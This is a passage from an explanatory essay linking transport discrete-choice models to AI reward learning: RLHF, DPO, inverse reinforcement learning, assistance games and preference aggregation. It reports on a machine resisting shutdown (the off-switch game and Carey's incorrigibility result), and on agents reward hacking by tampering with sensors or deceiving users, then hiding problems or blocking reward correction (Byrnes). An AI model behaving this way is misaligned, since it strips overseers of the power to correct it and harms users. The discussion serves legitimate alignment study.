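Limiting how hard a system optimises is more common in practice. Developers stop training early, or penalise a model for moving too far from the version they started with. The motorway experiment gives some support for limiting optimisation, because cars controlled by the smaller networks merged and those controlled by the larger ones didn't. In Pan and colleagues' Atari game, longer training first improved the true objective and then harmed it. But they could tell when to stop only because they could measure the true objective, which designers who need a proxy usually can't do. Stopping early also gives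 up whatever a more capable system could have achieved without exploiting the proxy.

Designers can also correct the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which is more forgiving than the one Skalse and colleagues used. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as a system's current behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. The proxy can therefore rank a few pairs of policies wrongly without being hackable, as long as maximising it leads to a result no worse than the reference policy's.

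The repair method uses feedback to correct a flawed reward, and the paper proves that the corrected reward isn't hackable in this sense. If a bus operator used its current timetable as the reference policy, the corrected reward would rule out the worst outcomes in this section, including the perfectly punctual network that takes passengers nowhere. It wouldn't guarantee any improvement on the current timetable.

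## Deriving an objective from what users choose and say

Correcting a flawed reward requires information about what people want. Transport economists have inferred this from travellers' choices since the early 1970s, when Daniel McFadden of the University of California, Berkeley, worked out how to estimate from commuters' journeys how much they dislike a minute of riding or waiting. Developers of language models now use the same equation as his method to turn people's judgements into a reward.

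### What a choice between two routes reveals

Suppose two bus routes connect the same suburb to the same offices. Route A takes 20 minutes of riding and 10 of waiting, and route B takes 32 and 4. If a minute of riding costs a passenger *a* and a minute of waiting costs *b*, the routes are worth

V_A = −(20a + 10b)

V_B = −(32a + 4b)

If all passengers had the same weights and cared about nothing else, they would all take the same route. Real passengers choose different routes because one wants a seat, another passes a bakery on the way to stop B, and a third misreads the timetable. The model accounts for these differences by adding a random term for each passenger and route, and assumes that each passenger takes the route with the higher total. *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) traces such random utility models to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927.

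McFadden assumed that the random terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two Gumbel terms follows the logistic curve, so the share of passengers who choose A has a simple formula:

P(A) = e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

This is the logit model. If the passengers split evenly between A and B, V_A must equal V_B, so 20a + 10b = 32a + 4b, which gives b = 2a. A minute of waiting therefore weighs as much as two minutes of riding.

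The even split fixes only the ratio of the weights. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, both routes are worth −4. If the operator cuts the wait on A to 5 minutes, A rises to −3 and its share to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent. Halving the weights would make that share 62 per cent, and doubling them would make it 88 per cent. The larger the weights, the more the choice depends on the listed times rather than on things the analyst left out. An analyst with records of many individual choices looks for the weights that make those choices most probable.

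The same method puts a price on time. If the fitted weights are 0.1 for a minute of riding and 0.5 for a pound of fare, passengers would pay 0.1/0.5 = £0.20 to avoid a minute of riding, or £12 an hour.

A well-known flaw of the logit formula is that the ratio between the shares of two options depends only on those two options. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the operator adds an identical blue bus. The formula predicts that a third will now drive, though nobody has a new reason to stop driving. Later versions, such as nested logit, deal with this by letting similar options share part of their random term.

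### The forecast for San Francisco's BART

Planners in 1970 mostly used gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume travel between two zones grows with their size and shrinks with the travel time between them. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, objects that these models discard details such as whether someone has a car available, and that they can hardly predict the effect of a new railway. He tested his alternative on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), then under construction. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, forecast how they would travel once the trains were running, and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975.

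| Journeys to work | Forecast | Actual, 1975 | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.1 too high |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 too high |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 1.2 too high |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 4.1 too low |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART initially forecast 258,500 total riders for 1975, but the actual number was 131,400.

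McFadden admits that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport. The red-bus flaw could account for part of the error, because the formula takes a new train's riders from cars and buses in equal proportion. Still, the model predicted the use of a kind of transport that the commuters had never tried, which is much harder than fitting choices they had already made.

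### Minutes that count double

Governments now use such weights to decide which transport projects to build. The Department for Transport's *TAG M3-2 public transport assignment*, a piece of British guidance from 2024, adds up a journey's parts into a single cost, measured in minutes of riding a train. It suggests these ranges for a typical city:

| Part of the journey | Weight |
|---|---|
| A minute on a train | 1 |
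| A minute on a bus | 1 to 1.4 |
| A minute on a tram | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| A minute walking to, from or between stops | 1.5 to 2 |
| A minute waiting | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Each change of vehicle | 2 to 10 minutes extra |

The May 2025 edition of the Department for Transport's *TAG unit A1-3 user and provider impacts*, which the Department has since replaced, doubles the value of time spent waiting or walking in assessments of whether a project is worth its cost. The figure for waiting comes from a review of more than 130 European estimates. Caltrans' *Cal-B/C Federal Comparison of Value Matrix* (2026) notes that US federal guidance also doubles the value of waiting time.

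The British guidance counts a minute of average lateness as 2.5 minutes of riding. With that weight, a planner can weigh less delay against a longer planned journey. Average passenger delay alone didn't allow this in the padding example, where the trip took 30, 36 or 45 minutes depending on the day. To account for unpredictability, the guidance also counts a minute of standard deviation in lateness as 1.4 minutes of average lateness, or 3.5 minutes of riding.

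| Planned journey | Average delay | Cost with average lateness | Cost with unpredictability as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 4.8 min | 42.0 | 62.0 |
| 36 min | 1.8 min | 40.5 | 53.1 |
| 45 min | 0 min | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The 36-minute timetable is best if only average lateness is counted, but the 45-minute one is easily the best once both terms are included. The guidance says that planners should ideally model both but often lack the data for the second, and it cites research suggesting that average lateness usually matters more. In this example it doesn't, so an operator who left out the second term for lack of data would choose the 36-minute timetable instead.

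Most of these values come from surveys that asked people to choose between hypothetical journeys. The Department for Transport regards real choices, such as paying to use the M6 toll motorway, as the most direct evidence, but finds it hard to collect enough data on them. For leisure trips, it tells planners to check whether their conclusions still hold when the value of time changes by 60 per cent.

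Part of the objective doesn't come from users. Richer people will pay more to save a minute, so an objective based on each person's willingness to pay would direct investment towards rich areas. To avoid this, the Department uses national averages for journeys outside working hours. It could not have derived that decision from travellers' choices, because the decision is about how much each traveller should count.

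Satisfying each user separately can also make everyone worse off. As Poole and Mackworth point out in *Foundations of Computational Agents*, a route planner that sends every driver down the quickest side street will eventually jam the side streets too. They suggest that the planner might instead serve some overall preference, but add that such a preference is difficult to define.

### The same equation for language models

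People can often tell which of two answers to a question they prefer, even though nobody can break a good answer down into measurable parts, as a transit trip can be broken down into riding and waiting minutes. In the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that such comparisons can be enough to train an agent. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked better.

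Their method relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item i has a strength p_i, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r gives

P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

which is McFadden's formula for two routes. Rawat makes the same identification. The answers replace the bus routes, the judge replaces the passenger, and the reward r replaces V. Chess ratings have this form as well. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 should win 73 per cent of comparisons, as would a player rated 174 Elo points above the opponent.

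Training a language model this way usually takes four steps.

1. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on good answers that people have written.
2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person ranks them. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs.
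3. The developers train a reward model, often a copy of the language model that outputs a number instead of text, to predict which answer in each pair the person preferred.
4. They use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In step 3, training reduces the average penalty over all the pairs. The penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. For example, if the model scores two answers 1.5 and 1.0, it gives the first a 62 per cent chance of being picked. The penalty is 0.47 if the person picks the first and 0.97 if they pick the second, which also leads to a larger correction to the scores. An analyst fits the weights on riding and waiting in the same way, but the reward model is a neural network with a very large number of weights instead of a formula with two.

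In step 4, developers usually limit how far the model can move from where it began. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the objective as the expected reward minus τ times a measure of the distance between the new model and the original. The best policy under this objective is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/τ)

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model would write answer y. Suppose the original writes a dull answer 80 per cent of the time and a better one 20 per cent of the time, and the better one scores 1 higher. With τ at 1, the trained model should write the better answer 40 per cent of the time. With τ at 0.5 the figure is 65 per cent, and at 0.1 it is above 99.9. A small τ therefore helps if the reward model is right and does the most damage if it is wrong.

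The formula also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = τ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + c

where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. When two answers to that prompt are compared, c cancels. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to train the language model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model.

The constant c also means that if people only compare answers to the same prompt, their judgements can't show whether a score of 2 on one prompt is better than a score of 1 on another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that, for a broad class of assumptions about the scores, asking people to compare answers to different prompts improves the quality of their labels. It also argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, and that an ordinary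 classifier can learn to do this.

Rawat warns that combining many people's judgements doesn't produce a neutral "human preference". The score depends on whom the developer asked and how often. Britain's transport department faced the same problem with rich and poor travellers and recorded how it chose to handle it, but a reward model averages judgements without anyone having to decide that it should.

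Errors in the same equation also matter differently in forecasting and training. McFadden used his weights to predict what commuters would do, so an error about a route that nobody used would not have affected his forecasts. A language model in training can write unusual answers because the reward model overrates them.

### Inferring a reward from a series of actions

People reveal preferences in how they act over time as well as in single choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to find a reward that would explain a record of someone's behaviour, assuming the person acted well by their own standards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for this in 2000.

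Suppose a passenger lets a packed bus go and waits 5 minutes for the next one. The ride takes 20 minutes, a minute of waiting costs twice as much as a minute of riding in a seat, and a minute of standing costs *s* times as much. If the passenger was sure of a seat on the next bus, boarding would have cost 20s and waiting cost 10 + 20 = 30, so s is at least 1.5. If the passenger expected only an even chance of a seat, then

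20s ≥ 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20s, so s ≥ 2

The answer inferred from the same behaviour depends on what the passenger believed about the next bus. Even if we know those beliefs, any larger *s* would explain the behaviour equally well. So would a reward of zero for everything, because then no action is better than any other. Researchers therefore need a further assumption to choose among the explanations.

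A common assumption is that a person takes a path with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the path's total reward. This is the logit model again, with whole paths as the options. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced it in 2008 and tested it on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

A reward learned this way can be as hard to interpret as a chess network. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to keep it interpretable by separately learning what each value means in practice, such as how safe or comfortable a given stretch of road is, and how much weight each person puts on each value. Their agent receives a separate reward for each value at each step, and a person's overall reward is a weighted sum of these. The model can therefore represent two drivers who agree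 about which road is safer but disagree about how much safety matters.

They test the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The drivers' weights are hard to recover when values are correlated. If the quickest road is usually also the most comfortable, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether speed or comfort matters more to them. Slater had the same trouble separating mobility from space in chess. Since the drivers are simulated, the tests can't show that real people's choices fit a weighted sum.

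The method also starts from a list of values that someone has identified. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe other work that obtains such lists from interviews or text. The algorithm can't assign a weight to a value missing from the list, however much data it gets. Samuel's checkers program was limited by its list of features in much the same way.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

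A designer's written objective is also a kind of behaviour, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that an agent can draw inferences from it. They assume that a designer writes an objective that works well in the situations the designer has in mind. The agent therefore infers which goals would have made this objective a good choice in those situations, and it remains uncertain among those goals when it meets a new situation.

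In their example, a designer who hasn't thought of lava writes rewards for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. An ordinary agent would act on whatever score its reward function happened to give lava. Their agent infers that the designer would have written the same rewards whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so the rewards are no evidence that lava is safe. It therefore plans for the worst case among the plausible goals and goes around the lava.

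The same reasoning applies to dispatching software. Suppose an operator told the software to minimise passenger delay when it could only hold trains for connections, and it later gains the power to cancel them. If the operator cares only about delay, cancelling a certain late train is worth 3,000 passenger-minutes. If the operator also counts stranding the train's passengers as a loss of 10,000, cancelling is worth −7,000. The original instruction fits both goals equally well, so if they were equally likely beforehand, they still are. Cancelling then has an expected value of −2,000, so the software should leave the train running or ask the operator.

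Planning for the worst removes much of the danger of giving an old objective to a system with new powers, but such cautious software would also refuse cancellations that passengers would have wanted. The caution also covers only the possible goals that the designer listed, so a designer who left "passengers left behind" out of both the objective and that list would get no protection against it.

### Assistance games

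Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues had given a more general version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They described a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The machine does better if it learns what the person wants, so the person benefits from making that easy to learn.

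In an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Harriet values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ could be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Her robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If Harriet ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips whenever θ was above 0.5 and would almost never make one of each. But if the robot responds to one of each by making 50 of each, the total is worth 1 + 50 = 51, while two paperclips followed by 90 more are worth 92θ, and two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ). Harriet should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The robot can do the same calculation, so when she makes one of each, it learns that she is nearly indifferent between paperclips and staples.

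In an assistance game, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would infer Harriet's preferences incorrectly, because it assumes that she is simply making what she likes best, when she is partly teaching.

People also state their wishes, usually vaguely. *From Strangers to Assistants* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home in which a robot prepares snacks for a user who gives hints, such as wanting something sweet and crunchy. The user's five traits, such as thirst or a sweet tooth, determine which two or four of ten items the user wants. Each correct item earns half a point and each wrong one loses a quarter, so the robot should fetch an item without asking only if the chance that it is wanted is above one-third. With two wanted items, there are 45 possible combinations, and a random pick would be right one time in five and lose points on average.

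Wang and colleagues' robot kept a running estimate of the user's traits from one visit to the next and reviewed the information it already had before asking a question. It outscored the other systems they tested and needed less conversation. But the user was played by a language model instructed to hint at the items without naming them. Real users may hint less helpfully or change their minds.

### Russell's case for an unsure machine

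Russell begins his argument in *Human Compatible* with the usual way of building AI, in which people write an objective and the machine pursues it. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more harm. The machine also has a reason to resist correction. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee can't do so while switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off if it can, even though survival isn't part of its objective.

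He proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy people's preferences, it starts out unsure what those preferences are, and what people do is its ultimate source of evidence about them. If someone reaches for the off switch, that is evidence the machine was about to do something they didn't want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) works out the mathematics. Suppose dispatching software plans to cancel a train and estimates a 70 per cent chance that this will save passengers the equivalent of 10,000 minutes and a 30 per cent chance that it will lose them the equivalent of 20,000.

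carry out the plan: 0.7 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 20,000 = 1,000

let a dispatcher who knows the answer decide: 0.7 × 10,000 = 7,000

The dispatcher stops the plan whenever it is bad, so asking is worth 6,000 more. The software has a reason to ask only while it is unsure whether the plan is good. If it were certain that the plan was good, asking and going ahead without asking would be worth the same.

The main difficulty is that people make mistakes. If the dispatcher is wrong 10 per cent of the time in each direction, asking is still worth 5,700. But if the software gives the plan a 95 per cent chance of being right, carrying it out is worth 8,500 and leaving it to the same dispatcher is worth 8,450, so the software does slightly better by not asking. Sometimes that would be right, as when a toddler tries to overrule a self-driving car. But the decision depends on the software's own estimates of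 how likely it is to be right and how often people are wrong.

Those estimates can be wrong. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that a machine can have reason to ignore a shutdown command if its designer gives it a mistaken model of people's preferences or of how they act on them. Carey argued that a safe system should allow shutdown even if that model is wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the related objection that a machine that has watched people long enough will have learned all it expects to learn from them, and will then gain nothing by deferring to them. If the true goal was never among the possibilities it considered, it will become confident in a wrong one. Russell answers that people's preferences are complicated and keep changing, so a well-designed machine should never become certain. That seems right about people, but it leaves the designer with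 the hard task of supplying a range of possible goals wide enough to contain the true one. The designer also has to specify how behaviour relates to preferences, which can't be determined from behaviour alone.

Assistance games are hard to solve outside small examples, and most developers don't train language models this way. A reward model normally gives each answer a single score, and training maximises that score. The main allowance for the score being wrong is a limit on how far the trained model can move from the original.

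### Principles, rubrics and ratings

Developers of language models also put written instructions into the reward. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) started from a short list of principles in plain English. The model answered a provocative request, criticised its answer against one of the principles and rewrote it. The developers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and the developers trained a reward model on these comparisons and on people's judgements about which answers were more helpful.

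A rubric is more specific, listing what a good answer to a particular question should contain, with points for each item. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 for asking about other symptoms, and subtract 4 for recommending a dose of a prescription drug. An answer that does only the first and last of these scores 1 out of 8. A language model marks which items apply to the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues (2025), used scores of this kind to train models on medical and scientific questions.

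The sum has the same form as Shannon's formula for chess, and people choose the features and weights in both. But a program can count doubled pawns exactly, while recognising a clear warning takes a learned judge, which can be wrong or swayed by flattery.

Developers also collect ratings from users, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI used these as an extra reward in an April 2025 update, which it soon withdrew. All of these sources mix hand-written and learned parts.

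| Source of the reward | What people write | What a model learns or judges |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by hired judges | Instructions for the judges | Which answer a judge would prefer |
| Principles | The principles | Which answer fits them better |
| Rubrics | The items and their points | Whether an answer contains each item |
| Users' ratings | Which ratings to count, and how much | Which answers users will rate highly |
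| Automatic checks, such as tests for a program | The tests | Nothing |

A developer who uses several of these measures also has to decide how to combine them. If a warmer tone raises users' ratings by 2 and lowers the rubric score by 1, the developer has to choose how many rating points a rubric point is worth. That choice is part of the objective, but users didn't make it, just as they didn't make the Department for Transport's choice to use average incomes.

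### Rewards from measurements, steered by users

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, argue that human judgement of answers is the wrong basis for training agents. In their view, people who rate a plan before anyone has tried it can reward only what they already understand, so an agent trained on their ratings can't discover strategies they would underrate. AlphaZero avoided this limit by learning from the results of games.

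They also want agents to learn from measured results in the world. A health assistant could receive rewards for changes in a user's heart rate, sleep and steps, and a language tutor for the user's exam results. People can also supply measurements, for instance by reporting whether a cake tasted good, as long as they report on the result and not the recipe.

No single measurement captures a user's goal, so Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network to select and combine measurements. If a user asks to get fitter, for example, the network turns the available measurements into a reward, which the agent learns to increase. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts how it combines the measurements to increase that satisfaction, so a few ratings can guide a large amount of learning.

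A bus operator might start with the British weights, which give each journey a reward of minus the riding time, minus twice the waiting time, minus 2.5 times the lateness. The scheduling agent shortens average waits by running more, smaller buses, but these fill up and passengers' satisfaction falls. The operator does not need to foresee the crowding, because it can respond to the fall in satisfaction by adding a penalty for each minute of standing. The agent then goes back to larger buses at busy times.

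Silver and Sutton think this could also correct dangerous objectives. In the thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, they say, people would show concern long before it used up the world's resources, and the reward could change in response.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that agents of this kind could become very capable, which is why the proposal worries him. An agent that learns to maximise a health score may find that tampering with the wristband works better than exercise, and one that learns to maximise reported satisfaction may find that deceiving or pressuring the user works better than helping. User feedback could correct such behaviour while the agent is weak. But a capable agent would foresee the change to its reward and judge it a loss by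 its present reward, so it would have a reason to hide the problem or prevent the correction.

The bus example shows how much depends on what the agent can do. Software that can only draw up schedules can't stop the operator from adding a penalty for standing, and it can influence passengers only through the service. For such software, Silver and Sutton's loop looks better than any fixed formula, as long as someone also consults the people who have stopped riding. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about updating an objective often enough supports this conclusion, but it doesn't support using the loop with an agent that can act faster than its users notice or change what they report.

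An agent that is trying to maximise its current reward would treat a new penalty for standing as an obstacle. In an assistance game, the agent is unsure what passengers want, so it has a reason to welcome the penalty as evidence of what they want. Silver and Sutton describe a reward that changes but don't explain how to train an agent to treat the changes as information about its goal. Byrnes considers this an open research problem and doubts that continually adjusting the reward will solve it.

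## Whether choices and ratings reveal what users want

The case for deriving an objective from users rests on four claims:

1. An agent should serve what its users want.
2. Users' choices and ratings show what they want.
3. A model fitted to those choices and ratings captures it.
4. An agent that optimises the model therefore serves its users.

A perfect model of passengers' ratings won't help if passengers give high ratings to things they later regret. A very good model can also fail once an agent starts seeking out options that the model overrates.

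### Adding up what different people want

Passengers on the same bus want different things, so an operator who wants to serve them all has to combine their wants. The usual theoretical answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose 1955 theorem Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Suppose that each person's preferences meet the standard conditions for expected utility, so that a number U_i(x) describes how much person i likes outcome x. Suppose the agent's preferences meet them too, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the agent prefers x to y whenever everybody does. Then the agent's utility must be a weighted sum:

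U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + w_nU_n(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should assign each possibility the same probability.

Giving everyone's utility equal weight means little unless the utilities are on the same scale. Suppose Ann assigns 1 to an evening bus and 0 to an extra morning bus, and Ben does the reverse. The two options tie. If Ben's numbers are multiplied by ten, they still describe the same choices, but the morning bus wins by 10 to 1. Ben's choices can't show which scale is right, so somebody else has to decide.

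Training a reward model on many people's comparisons also combines their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that this practice is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. The Borda count can produce odd results.

| | 55 passengers | 45 passengers | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More peak buses | 1st | 3rd | 110 |
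| Evening bus | 2nd | 1st | 145 |
| Evening bus that skips the hospital | 3rd | 2nd | 45 |

The evening bus wins, but if the operator had asked only about the first two proposals, more peak buses would have won by 55 to 45. Adding a proposal that every passenger considers worse than the evening bus changed the winner. Whoever picks the options therefore has some control over the result.

The question people are asked also matters. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers may accurately measure enjoyment, but they don't settle whether the model should write such stories, and the developers might give copyright holders a veto. Average ratings can also be wrong about harm. If most judges don't recognise an antisemitic trope, a model trained on their ratings will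 learn that the trope is acceptable. This is a reason to give more weight to ratings from the people it targets.

In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) call combining values a normative problem as well as an optimisation problem. This is a reason for operators and developers to publish the rule they used to combine values. It isn't a reason to prefer a hand-written objective, since whoever writes one also decides whose interests count.

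### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Adding up utilities assumes that each person has a complete ranking of the options. The philosopher Ruth Chang disputes that assumption. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) explains her argument using a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where only taste matters and the person has tried both.

A person may find neither pie nor sorbet tastier. If the two were exactly equal, improving the pie slightly by adding whipped cream would make it tastier than the sorbet. But the person may prefer pie with cream to plain pie and still not find it tastier than the sorbet. In that case, the plain pie and the sorbet weren't equal. Chang says that such options are "on a par".

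A single utility number for each dessert cannot represent a user who prefers pie with cream to plain pie but considers neither version better or worse than sorbet. Plain pie and sorbet would need equal numbers, U(pie) = U(sorbet), and since cream raises the pie's number, pie with cream would have to rank above sorbet. These preferences can be represented by scoring richness and freshness separately. Suppose plain pie gets 8 for richness and 2 for freshness, sorbet gets 2 and 8, and pie with cream gets 9 and 2. If one dessert counts as better only when it scores at least as high on both qualities and higher on one, pie with cream is better than plain pie, but neither is better or worse than sorbet.

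A sceptic could explain the same choices without parity. Perhaps the person wants something rich on half the days and something fresh on the others. Cream improves the pie every day, but not enough to make it better than sorbet on a day when the person wants something fresh. One dessert would then be better on any single day, and a record of many days' choices would still match what Chang's account predicts. Her argument therefore depends on what the person can tell when comparing the two desserts on a single occasion, which can't be learned by fitting a model to choices.

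Goodman concludes that AI can't resolve hard choices and shouldn't try. On Chang's view, when the reasons don't settle a choice, a person can still choose rationally by committing to one option, and that commitment then becomes a reason for it. A system that picked for them would take away their chance to make that commitment.

How much this matters depends on the task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people are used to trading time against comfort. A passenger who pays £1 to save five minutes hardly faces a dilemma, but a town may well face one if it can afford only an evening bus for hospital cleaners or a faster train for commuters. Software could still discard any plan that is worse for both groups than another plan, and let the town choose among the rest.

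### Choices people regret

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a well-meaning online platform can make its users worse off. Its example is a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps after a guest has eaten nearly all of it. The guest may love crisps or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away, and the host cannot tell which from how much the guest has eaten.

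In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item on the platform is worth v on average to the reflective side until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After any item, the impulsive side grabs the next one with probability p, whether or not the reflective side wants it. The average length of a session, in items, and its average net value to the reflective side are

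length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those the user consumed after having had enough. If the value would be negative, the user's reflective side never opens the app.

With v at 2 and W at 1, the formulas give these results:

| | q | p | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
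| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More compulsive still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As compulsive as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| More interesting instead | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A ten-item session can have a value of 10 or zero to the user, and the platform can't tell which from the session's length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how compulsive its content is, the version with the longest sessions always gives the user zero value. A platform that kept adjusting its content to lengthen sessions would see them grow steadily longer until the user suddenly quit.

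In the model, making content more compulsive can help the user up to a point if the items that are hardest to resist are also more enjoyable. The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often real platforms are in each situation. It also treats the reflective side's wants as the user's true wants. That seems right for crisps, but somebody who plans every evening and resents each unplanned hour with friends might be wrong to put the plans first.

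Travel choices have a milder version of this fault. A commuter may drive every day because they started doing so when they moved house, without checking whether a new bus would be quicker. A model fitted to the commuter's choices would represent the habit as a strong dislike of buses.

### Wants that shrink to fit what is on offer

Ratings can also be a poor guide to what users want, even though people give them after some reflection. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued that people adjust what they want to what they can get.

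Suppose an operator withdraws its last evening bus. In the first year, 200 of its 1,000 passengers say they want it back. Over the next few years, 80 of them buy cars and stop using the buses, and 90 give up evening classes or move to day shifts and stop thinking about the evening bus. In a new survey, only 30 of the remaining 920 passengers ask for an evening service, a fall from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. Passengers' choices agree with the survey, since nobody travels in the evening, so the operator could honestly report that its passengers don't want an evening bus.

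The survey missed the 80 people who left, but better sampling would find them. The 90 who adapted are a harder problem because they took part and answered truthfully. Some may now prefer their evenings at home, and it would be patronising to tell them they are mistaken. Others would go back to the classes at once if the bus returned. The survey can't distinguish between these two groups, but a six-month trial of the bus might.

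A passenger who comes to prefer the bus after learning that it is quicker than they thought is better informed than before. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, someone who adapts to a lack of options is no better informed, so there is no special reason to treat their later preference as the true one.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences. In their account, people construct preferences from values and reasons, and a ranking of two options leaves out the reasons. A passenger who prefers the 8:05 to the 8:15 may care about a seat, a connection or a friend on board, and each reason would lead to a different choice when the timetable changes. Preferences also change and conflict, so an instruction to satisfy them is incomplete.

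They also think developers misdescribe their own methods. A judge who compares two answers for helpfulness or truthfulness is applying a standard, not reporting a personal want, and the rating is evidence of how well an answer meets that standard. They propose making such standards the explicit target. A system should follow the norms that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate those norms.

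The strongest argument for relying on users' preferences is that otherwise developers, officials or the loudest participants in negotiating the norms would decide what a good assistant does. Their decisions would reflect their own preferences, and most people know more about their own lives than any committee does.

Defenders can also accept the examples of the crisps and the evening bus. The guest who regrets the crisps would prefer not to have eaten them. Kleinberg and colleagues measure the user's loss by what the user wants on reflection, so they object to inferring preferences from behaviour, not to serving preferences. An agent could aim to satisfy informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the facts and had time to think.

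Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial answer. Informed preferences help when someone is mistaken, but not when the person's values themselves change through commitment, drift or addiction, because the person then has different informed preferences at different times.

The two views differ most clearly when a role has duties that its users would rather it dropped. Suppose a bus with 40 people on board and plenty of empty seats approaches a stop where one person is waiting. Stopping would delay each passenger by a minute, while driving past would make the person wait 30 minutes for the next bus. Driving past therefore saves 40 passenger-minutes and adds 30, so it reduces total delay. Under a norm that buses stop for waiting passengers, however, the driver should stop. A defender of preferences would reply that the passengers might prefer that norm, since each of them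 is sometimes the one at the stop. That is a good reply, but it changes the question from what people want on this journey to which rules they want, and journey records contain little evidence about the latter.

### One choice, two explanations

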